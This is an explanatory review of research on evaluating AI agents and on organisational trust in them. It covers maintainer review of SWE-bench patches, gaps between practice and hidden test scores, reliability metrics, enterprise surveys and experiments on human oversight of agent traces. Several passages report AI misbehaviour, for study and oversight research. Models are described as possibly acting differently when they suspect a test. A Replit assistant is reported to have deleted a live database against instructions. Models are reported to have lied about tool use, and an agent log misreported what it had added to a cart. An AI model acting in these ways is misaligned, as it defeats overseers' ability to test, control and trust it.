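SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An agent solves an issue if its code passes the tests, but in the projects themselves, a maintainer must also accept the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 code changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They did not know which changes came from AI.

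The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so their decisions were evidently somewhat subjective. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose changes were accepted for 34 percent of the issues would therefore score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

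Some of the rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke existing code or didn't fix the original problem. Models with similar test scores could also differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the study's 95 issues, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR judged its code to be of substantially lower quality than that of Anthropic's models.

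The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue.

The figure of one half is probably too high for today's agents. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and code quality had already improved between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects. METR suspects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. But the study shows how much a test score can leave out when the test covers only part of what the people receiving the work care about.

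A retailer could copy the design by mixing the agent's refunds that passed testing with refunds made by clerks, then asking service managers which they would approve, without saying who made each one. The clerks' refunds are a baseline. If managers reject a fifth of them, a similar rejection rate for the agent is no reason to keep it out of service.

### Scores on practice cases and hidden cases

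*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far results on familiar cases carry over to new ones. Each of its 26 engineering tasks gives an agent some practice cases, then grades the finished product on hidden cases. One task asks for a program that turns technical drawings into 3D parts, and grades it on drawings the agent has never seen. Fourteen models, some as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted each task eight times.

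The agents' work scored 18 points higher on the practice cases than on the hidden ones, across the 21 tasks where the researchers could score both. The gap depended heavily on how the hidden cases differed from the practice cases. It averaged about 11 points on the nine tasks where both sets came from the same source, and was at most about three points on five of them. It was 67 to 70 points on two tasks that tested whether a method would transfer to new machines or new regions. In software engineering, one attempt in seven passed every practice check and then scored zero on the hidden cases.

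Cole and colleagues gave some finished runs an extra hour and told the agents to check every change against the practice cases, keeping the original unless a change proved better. These agents scored no higher than agents given a neutral instruction. The models did not expect the drop either. When the researchers asked them to forecast their hidden scores, their forecasts were 21 points too high on average.

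The practice scores were much better for comparing models. They ranked the fourteen models in almost the same order as the hidden scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, whose practice scores were 35 points too high and would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports a similar pattern across eight benchmarks, where researchers who ran only some of the tasks could predict agents' rankings better than their absolute scores.

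Cole and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, rejecting any that leading agents already did well, and the hidden cases are still tests, not real service. The 18-point gap therefore can't be applied to refunds. But a retailer's developers are in much the same position as the agents in this study if they keep adjusting a prompt until it passes the release suite. The suite then becomes their practice cases, and its pass rate will tend to overstate how well the agent performs. They can avoid this by reserving some tasks for the final check only.

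### Consistency, robustness and predictability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure what a single success rate leaves out. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors, running each task five times.

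Consistency means getting the same result on every attempt at a task. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the task's score is

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves 60 percent of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent that has a 60 percent chance on every task has a true score of only 0.04, although its success rate is the same. With just five attempts per task the measure is generous, since an agent that succeeded or failed at random, like a coin toss, would still average 0.2. Even so, the models' scores for consistent outcomes were low. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

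Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under altered conditions by its normal rate, with a maximum of 1. They made tools fail 20 percent of the time, changed the format of the data, and had a model rephrase each task in five ways. Most agents handled the failures and new formats well, though the researchers warn that these cover only some of the changes that agents meet in service. Rephrasing the instructions lowered success rates more, especially on GAIA, but most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks.

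Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it has probably failed. After each task, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent that always answers 80 and succeeds 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help decide which refunds to pass to a clerk. On the airline tasks, nearly all agents were overconfident, and for most of them the ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A retailer that lets its agent decide when to ask for help should therefore test that decision separately.

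Over the 24 months, success rates rose steadily, while the combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little. That score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Companies have since released stronger models, so current agents may be more reliable than those tested.

The study shows that an agent can have a high success rate and still behave erratically, so both are worth measuring. Rabanser and colleagues did not follow any agent into service, so the study does not show that the new measures predict failures there. They argue that their measures could have given early warning of known incidents, such as when a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions. This is plausible, but it is easier to match a measure to a known failure than to predict a new one.

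### Models that suspect a test

Some recent models often suspect that they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A firm that relies on pre-release tests may therefore be measuring how its agent behaves when it suspects a test, which could differ from how it behaves with customers. For example, a refund agent might check identity on every test run but sometimes skip the check in service. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem if they all contained the same clues, such as a shop with only twelve orders and customers who explain themselves perfectly.

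An agent may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. The retailer can look for a change by comparing how often the agent breaks a rule in tests and in live traces. It can also make its tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. The model labelled almost all traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of realistic simulations (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

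### Would tests built from live use predict better?

Building tests from what happens in service and refreshing them often seems to remedy many of these problems. Buleandra advises teams to go back to their live traces regularly, because products and users change. Even before launch, teams can start from companies' real needs. *AlphaEval* (2026), for example, contains 94 tasks derived from the production requirements of firms that use agents. But a realistic task may still be a poor predictor, and the only way to find out is to compare forecasts with later results.

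OpenAI has tested whether its chat models' behaviour before release predicts their behaviour afterwards. It took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. It then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and compared these rates with those after release. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

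In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. In the 13 cases they could compare with OpenAI's older tests, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times. The older tests were right seven times, about as often as a coin toss.

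Those older tests also consisted of real prompts from live use that had made earlier models misbehave, so they resemble the suite of past failures that many firms build. An ordinary sample of recent traffic predicted behaviour better. A retailer still needs the double-refund test to catch an old fault, but it should base its forecast on a random sample of last month's complaints.

Even the forecasts from replayed conversations were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a predicted rate of 10 in 100,000 might turn out to be 15. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But for the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed a lot, the forecasts came closer than that assumption in eight. If a retailer makes only a small change to its agent, last month's confirmed failure rate may be as good a forecast as any test.

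The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers expected 1.7 of every 100,000 replies to involve using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but later found 35.2. Like most of their large errors, this one arose mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, which is another instance of the model gap.

This gap is harder to close for agents, because a tool's answer may depend on files or records that have changed since the original run. OpenAI tried the method on 120,000 runs of coding agents used by its employees, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. At first, the simulated runs passed for real ones only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the model the original files and a store of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if simulated and real runs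 were indistinguishable.

OpenAI regenerated only one reply at a time, which further limits what replaying conversations can show about a refund agent. If the retailer's new version asks for a postcode where the old one asked for an order number, the recording contains no answer, and another model has to make one up. Like any sample, the replayed conversations can also miss rare failures.

There is less evidence for refreshing tests often. Williams and colleagues found that using the most recent conversations can reduce forecasting errors, but they studied one company's chat products and measured misbehaviour rather than task completion. None of this research compares how well a fixed test suite and one renewed from live traces predict failures with customers for two similar business agents. A retailer can collect its own evidence by recording its expected failure rate before each release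 and comparing it with the rate that reviewers later confirm.

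## Does weak evaluation make organisations trust agents less?

If the refund agent passes its release tests and then pays a customer twice, the retailer may lose trust in the agent, the tests, or both. A manager who no longer trusts the tests may still think the agent is good. Another manager may distrust the agent because it failed a test she trusts.

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies about agents and their tests in June, July and August 2026. The samples were small, and some of the published percentages describe different groups of firms, so they are easy to misread. Psychology experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they mostly involved individuals using much simpler software. Whether weak evaluation reduces trust matters for adoption if McKinsey is right that trust supports sustained use.

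### Trust in the agent and trust in its tests

In a July 2025 Harvard Business Review survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 6 percent fully trusted agents with core business processes (Fortune, 2025). Another 43 percent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent kept them to supervised or noncore work. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which both sell software for building agents, sponsored the survey.

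A year later, VentureBeat found that 5 percent of its respondents fully trusted automated evaluation. The earlier 6 percent figure measured trust in agents to do important work, not trust in the tests used to judge them.

Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of trust are connected. If a new version of the refund agent passes its tests, the odds that it is good enough to release become

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad).

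Suppose a manager thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the new version is good enough, or odds of 4 to 1. If the tests pass 95 percent of good versions and 19 percent of bad ones, a pass multiplies the odds by five, and she can be about 95 percent confident. If the tests pass bad versions as often as good ones, a pass should leave her confidence at 80 percent.

A manager who learns that her tests are weak loses a reason to trust the agent but gains no evidence against it. Her trust should return to whatever level her other evidence supports. If she was enthusiastic before the tests, she may stay enthusiastic. Better tests can also rightly lower trust when they reveal faults that the old ones missed.

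When an agent fails in front of a customer, the failure is evidence against both the agent and the tests it passed. Firms that have had such a failure are therefore a good place to look for lost trust.

### Half of firms had a failure that their tests missed

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers the June survey of 157 people at companies with at least 100 employees. About 38 percent had the final say on buying AI, and another 34 percent recommended or influenced purchases. Respondents chose to take part, so the sample is not random, and VentureBeat calls the results directional.

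Half of the respondents said that in the past 12 months their organisation had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer. A quarter said it had happened more than once. Another 36 percent reported no such failure, 8 percent ran no tests before release, and 6 percent didn't track causes closely enough to know.

The 50 percent must be half of all respondents, because the four answers add up to 100 percent with the non-testers included. VentureBeat at one point describes it as half of the organisations that run evaluations, but the figure for that group is about 54 percent.

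This could happen even if tests fail much less than half the time. If a retailer releases 24 new versions of its agent a year, and each has a 3 percent chance of passing the tests and then failing a customer, the retailer has a 52 percent chance of at least one such failure that year. VentureBeat also counts anything from an incorrect output to a broken workflow as a failure, so a wrong answer about opening hours would count, and so would a $90 refund for a $45 kettle.

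The figure for trust needs even more care because VentureBeat asked people which limitation most reduced their trust in automated evaluation, not how much they trusted it. Five percent, or about eight people, answered that they fully trusted it. The most common complaint, from 29 percent, was that test results matched real-world outcomes poorly. Bias or inconsistency came next at 21 percent, followed by a lack of explanation for verdicts at 18 percent and worries about data leaks or privacy at 17 percent.

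A respondent who mostly trusts her tests but knows of one weakness would naturally name it. The other 95 percent therefore include people with mild reservations as well as people who think their tests are worthless. The same respondents rated their satisfaction with their current evaluation tools at 3.8 out of 5 on average, which doesn't suggest widespread dissatisfaction.

VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026), a news article about the same survey, nevertheless describes confidence in automated testing as "collapsing". A single survey can't show that confidence fell, and VentureBeat had rebuilt the questionnaire for June, so its own report rules out comparisons with the April and May results.

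The article also warns that larger companies are in more danger. Of those with at least 2,500 employees, 70 percent allowed or were building towards software changes without human review, compared with 64 percent of smaller companies. More of the larger companies also reported failures (54 percent, compared with 48 percent). But only 57 respondents came from larger companies, so each gap would have disappeared if three or four of them had answered differently.

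The way respondents judge their evaluations may be part of the problem. When VentureBeat asked for their main measure of success in evaluation, 36 percent chose consistency, meaning the same verdict on the same behaviour every time, and only 18 percent chose a reduction in failures. Consistency is useful, but a consistent grader can still miss failures, for example if it ignores the identity check on every run.

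### Trust in the tests rose in July

In July, 13 percent of 108 respondents said they trusted automated evaluation, up from 5 percent in June, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a customer-experience consultancy's summary of the survey. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* describes this as full trust nearly tripling. The number of people rose from about eight to about 14, and they were not the same people. With random samples, chance would produce a difference that large only a few times in 100, but these samples were not random.

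The share who complained that tests matched reality poorly fell from 29 to 19 percent. This is not really separate evidence, because "fully trust" was an answer to the same question, and if more people choose it, fewer are left to choose a complaint.

In July, 49 percent of respondents reported a failure that their tests had missed, almost the same share as in June. This unchanged figure is weak evidence for Renascence's conclusion that confidence has risen without the evidence to support it, though the conclusion may be right. If the July survey repeated the June question about the past 12 months, the two periods share 11 months. Even if every firm had fixed its tests at the end of June, most of the failures reported in July would have happened before the fix.

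### Fewer firms were willing to drop human review in August

The next survey pointed the other way. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's results from 140 respondents in August. Of those whose organisations test before release, 61 percent had seen an agent or feature pass and then fail a customer. The comparable figure for June was about 54 percent, and samples of this size can easily differ by seven points through chance. Headlines that compare the 61 percent with June's 50 percent, which was calculated on a different base, make the problem seem to have grown quickly.

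The larger change was in what firms would let agents do. VentureBeat asked whether an agent may deploy a code or system change based on automated tests, without human review. The table gives the results for all three months. The June figures for firms with agents are ranges because they depend on how many of the remaining 12 percent of respondents had agents.

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
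| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Had a failure that tests missed, all respondents | 50% | 49% | – |
| Had a failure that tests missed, firms that test | about 54% | – | 61% |
| Fully trust automated evaluation | 5% | 13% | – |
| Allow or are building towards unreviewed changes, all respondents | 66% | – | 47% |
| Allow or are building towards unreviewed changes, firms with agents | 66–75% | 75% | 56% |
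| Expect to keep human approval, firms with agents | 22–25% | 20% | 42% |

The June figure of 66 percent includes firms without autonomous agents, while the July figure of 75 percent excludes them, so there may have been no rise on the same base. The fall in August remains after correcting for this difference. The share of firms with agents that expected to keep human approval also doubled, a change Plumb reports as statistically significant.

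People with the final say on buying AI made up 53 percent of respondents in August, up from 44 percent in July. Plumb points out that support for unreviewed changes also fell among these decision-makers, from 88 to 61 percent. They were more supportive than other respondents in both months, so their larger share should have raised the overall August figure. With July's mix of respondents, the August figure would have been about 55 percent instead of 56.

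The two groups may have differed in other ways, though. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent between July and August. So many companies are unlikely to have adopted one supplier's tools within a month, so VentureBeat probably reached a rather different set of companies. That could also explain some of the fall in willingness to drop human review.

Plumb says that both samples were self-selected and may not represent companies in general, and that the data does not show why the answers changed. The survey took place before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier AI development on 12 September, so the fall can't be a response to his call.

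The question is about software changes and covers only one kind of trust, so the answers don't show that firms stopped trusting agents because their tests failed. A retailer could let its refund agent pay out thousands of dollars a day unsupervised and still insist that a person approve every change to its code. Respondents also didn't seem to be giving up on tests. Asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30 percent chose human review, 26 percent observability tools and 21 percent automated evaluation, much as in July. Plumb suggests that companies are happy to use automated tests as evidence but don't want to base a release on them alone. That fits the figures well and is a sensible position for a firm whose tests have missed something.

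### Why would a firm drop human review after a failure?

According to VentureBeat's July results, firms that had suffered a customer-facing failure trusted automated evaluation much less than other firms did, and firms without a failure accounted for most of the rise in trust. But the firms that had suffered a failure were also the most likely to be removing people from release decisions, so they seemed to be relying more on automated evaluation even though they trusted it less.

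Renascence puts the share of such firms at 85 percent in its headline, but the article gives no figure for firms without a failure, so the size of the difference is unclear. Only about 53 of the 108 July respondents had reported a failure. With two groups of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 16 percentage points.

VentureBeat says that a failure speeds up the move to autonomy. A survey that questions each firm once can't establish that, and the pattern has several other possible explanations.

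Firms that release more agents have more opportunities to fail. At the 3 percent risk per release used above, a firm with six releases a year has a 17 percent chance of at least one failure, compared with 52 percent for a firm with 24. The busier firm also has more to gain from skipping human review, because it has four times as many releases to check. Failures and autonomy would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

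The order of events may also be the reverse of what the headline implies. A retailer might have stopped reviewing changes in January and had a failure in March because nobody was reviewing them. If it kept that policy, the July figures would count it as a firm that had a failure and wants less review.

Some firms may simply be better at noticing failures. In June, 51 percent of VentureBeat's respondents monitored only whether their agents were working, and 23 percent ran automated checks on whether the answers were right. A firm in the larger group could have had several failures without knowing it. A survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by the communications company Sinch, described in the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, shows a similar pattern. Overall, 74 percent of organisations had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch,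 compared with 81 percent of those with the most mature governance. Good governance seems unlikely to make agents worse. Firms with better governance probably notice more problems and are more ready to act on them, or they run more agents.

A failure can also lower trust in human review. If a person approved the version that went on to pay customers twice, the manager knows that both the tests and the reviewer missed the fault. She may decide to spend the reviewer's salary on better tests. That would explain low trust today alongside plans for autonomy next year, since the survey counts firms still building towards it.

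Or the decision may have little to do with trust. A manager with a cost-cutting target may remove the reviewer despite privately expecting trouble.

VentureBeat could separate these explanations by asking a few more questions. If the number of releases explains the pattern, the pattern should disappear among firms that release equally often. Asking when firms gave their agents autonomy and when the failures happened would show which came first. If the difference lies in detection, it should shrink among firms that monitor their agents equally well. Asking whether a person had approved the faulty version would show how often human review had also failed.

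Testing whether failures change policy would require surveying the same firms repeatedly and comparing those that had a failure with similar firms that didn't. VentureBeat's monthly surveys can't do this because each one reaches a different group. Until someone does such a study, the number of releases seems the most likely explanation, because it doesn't require assuming that any firm behaves strangely.

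### What people do after seeing software make a mistake

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees the errors. The best-known ones are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In several of its five studies, participants had to use information from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and how accurate each one was. Others saw a person's predictions, both sets, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's future predictions or to a person's.

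The model was more accurate than the people. But participants who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who hadn't. This was true even of participants who had watched it beat the human forecaster.

Participants who knew nothing about the model's record were more willing to rely on it than those who saw accurate evidence of its performance, even though the model was the better option. This challenges the idea that evaluation builds trust. A retailer's managers might also be put off an agent if they are shown every mistake it made in testing, even if the retailer's clerks make more mistakes.

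The effect may be milder with a refund agent, for two reasons. Participants saw the model err again and again because nearly every forecast of a student's performance is off by some amount, but a refund agent gets most refunds exactly right. Participants also saw individual predictions, whereas a risk committee usually sees a pass rate.

Later experiments suggest that people don't dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants followed the advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did. These participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so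 the findings are compatible with those of the earlier experiments.

In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) compared human and automated advisers. They found no general preference for human advice, but after a piece of bad advice, people's use of the automated adviser fell more than their use of the human one. People seem fairly willing to try software, but less forgiving of its mistakes than of a colleague's.

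### How trust recovers

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust an imperfect model's forecasts. These participants chose to use the model much more often than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. Allowing only small adjustments worked almost as well as allowing large ones.

Visible improvement also helps. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. Once they had seen both make errors, they relied on the algorithm less, but this difference disappeared when the algorithm got better with experience. A retailer that fixes the double refund and shows its clerks that the new version handles timeouts properly may therefore recover more trust than one that fixes it without telling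 them.

Explaining why a system might err can also restore trust in it, but that trust isn't always warranted. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid didn't deserve it.

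An incident report that clearly explains why an agent paid twice ("the payment service timed out and the agent tried again") may reassure managers whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. Rerunning the test after the fix gives them a better reason for confidence.

### When a test score and experience disagree

Most of these experiments showed people the software's mistakes but not its test results. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examined the effects of both. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a machine-learning model. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy, supposedly measured on cases left out of its training data, and the accuracy participants observed for themselves. They measured how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's and how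 much they said they trusted it.

Stated and observed accuracy both affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what people had observed. A good test score therefore makes people trust software more, but once they have experience of their own, they also take that into account.

At a retailer, the clerks have direct experience of the agent, while a risk committee has little except the test report. Weak evaluation should therefore affect the committee's trust more than the clerks', provided the committee knows the evaluation is weak. If it sees only that 94 percent of tests passed, it may keep trusting a bad agent until it learns of the failures some other way.

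People who lack good evidence also find substitutes for it. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people judged a model partly by how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. A clerk may likewise come to trust an agent on suspected fraud because it always agrees with her about cracked kettles. Without proper tests, her trust may be no lower but less well matched to what the agent can do.

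All these experiments used software that gives advice or makes predictions, and participants risked at most a small bonus. An agent acts by itself, and an organisation decides through committees and budgets. A retailer with 60 shops could run a more relevant experiment by giving every shop the same refund agent and randomly choosing 30 managers to receive a full test report, including the kinds of refund the agent handles badly. The other 30 would learn only that the agent had passed its tests. After three months, the retailer would compare how many refunds, and which kinds, each group let the agent handle without approval.

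If the managers with the full report gave the agent more of the work it does well and less of what it does badly, the report would have improved their trust, even if the total amount of work stayed the same. If both groups gave it the same work, the retailer could conclude that the details of its testing made little difference to how much its managers trusted the agent.

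## Does seeing an agent's steps help people judge it correctly?

A manager can learn from a test report how often the refund agent fails, but a clerk has to judge one refund at a time. If the retailer starts showing clerks the trace of each run and they then accept more of the agent's decisions, the traces have apparently increased their trust. But the retailer still doesn't know whether the clerks are accepting more good decisions, more bad ones, or both.

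In several experiments, people who saw an AI's reasons or steps became more willing to accept its work, or more confident in their judgments of it, but not much better at spotting its mistakes. There are exceptions, and many of the studies are small.

### Accepting more decisions, or the right ones

Suppose the agent makes 100 refund decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a clerk accepts or rejects each one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong answer and underreliance as rejecting a right one. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, combine the two in a single score:

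calibrated trust = (right decisions accepted + wrong decisions rejected) / all decisions.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) instead measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The table shows both measures for three invented cases.

| | No steps shown | Steps that only reassure | Steps that inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 60 | 68 | 68 |
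| Right decisions rejected | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 86% | 70% |
| Calibrated trust | 70% | 70% | 86% |
| False trust | 14% | 21% | 3% |

With the reassuring steps, the clerk accepts 16 more decisions than before, but eight of those are wrong, so her calibrated trust stays at 70 percent. With the informative steps, she accepts no more than she did at the start but judges 86 decisions correctly. A retailer that counted only acceptances would prefer the reassuring steps.

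The score also needs a baseline, because a clerk who accepted every decision unread would score 80 percent here, and 98 percent with an agent that was right 98 percent of the time. The share of wrong decisions that people catch is therefore worth reporting separately, especially if one fraudulent refund costs more than several delayed honest ones.

### Explanations also sold wrong answers

Researchers encountered this problem before companies had language-model agents. Many studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would improve their results. In one study, people classifying incomes were right 65 percent of the time alone and 73 percent with the AI's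 help, while the AI alone was right 75 percent of the time.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI models that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest saw both along with an explanation, such as highlighting of the words that supported the recommendation.

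People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no measurable benefit. On beer reviews, participants were 89 percent accurate when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88 percent accurate when they also saw highlighting for the recommended answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

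On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less. If that is right, explanations are safest in cases clerks can judge without help, such as cracked kettles, and riskiest with a kind of fraud they have never seen.

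*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found something similar with language models. People who saw the model's reasoning accepted 64.5 percent of its answers as correct, and 41.9 percent of those were wrong. People who saw a summary of the reasoning accepted slightly fewer answers, but 43.6 percent of those were wrong. False trust was lowest among people who saw arguments both for and against the answer. Each group had only 25 people, so the small differences between groups mean little. Still, a clerk may well judge better if the screen also shows her the best reason to refuse a refund.

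People don't always rely on AI too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI models. When teams started with the right answer, the AI misled them only 1.7 percent of the time, and they missed 3.9 percent of their chances to benefit from its help. But when one of the models agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed chances rose to 64.5 percent.

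### Letting people edit the agent's plan

People might judge an agent better if they took part in its work. He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested this with 248 participants and a simulated assistant that handled six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

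None of this improved calibrated trust overall. Calibrated trust in the plans averaged about 50 percent in every group. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every original plan would also have scored 50 percent, and most participants came close to doing that. Among those who could not edit the plans, only 3 to 21 percent distrusted a given flawed plan, evidently because the flawed plans looked plausible.

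Catching a mistake is also different from correcting it. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) separately measures how often people classify an answer correctly and how often their feedback on a wrong answer leads to a right one. In the assistant experiment, participants often edited plans that needed no correction. The alarm plan had a perfect quality score of 5 before editing, but afterward it averaged 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in another, and the alarm was wrong more often.

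Involving participants did help with some faults. The currency plan had combined two transactions into one step, so the assistant always missed one. When participants could edit the plan, between 10 and 13 percent of attempts succeeded, up from none. In the trip task, the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting participants check each action raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent when the plan was left unedited. Editing plans and checking actions both made the work more demanding.

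In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust a model's output made them use it more and predict better. The assistant's plans, however, had several steps and strict formatting rules, so people had more ways to make them worse. The assistant also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. A current agent would make fewer mistakes, but people would then have more good plans to spoil and fewer bad ones from which to learn what a mistake looks like.

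### People checking agent traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and could watch its browser, read its log and intervene. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three of the participants noticed.

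The second study compared three summaries of finished runs:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still misread a price or refund the wrong item.

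For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to the relevant screenshot and text. They compared this with the ordinary display, using an agent that ran on GPT-5. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display.

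When participants caught a mistake, they caught it faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6, which was about as confident as when they accepted a right one. The checklist may have contributed, because it showed a green tick whenever the agent's trace marked a requirement as complete, even if it wasn't.

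These figures are rough because each study had only 12 people. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from testing a visual display of coding agents' traces on 20 people with experience of such agents. They answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong or why, and were faster and more accurate with the display than with the original log.

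The two results are compatible. Participants asked to locate an error know there is one, whereas a clerk looking at an ordinary refund doesn't know whether anything is wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) plants errors in a model's reasoning and scores separately whether people notice that something is wrong and whether they pick the faulty step. A clear trace may therefore be more useful to an engineer investigating a known double refund than to a clerk approving her fiftieth refund of the day.

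### Can people rely on an agent's stated reasons?

Reading a trace carefully helps less if the agent's account of its work is wrong. One participant in the first browsing study ordered pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Anyone could have caught that mistake by looking at the cart, but a false account of *why* the agent did something is much harder to check.

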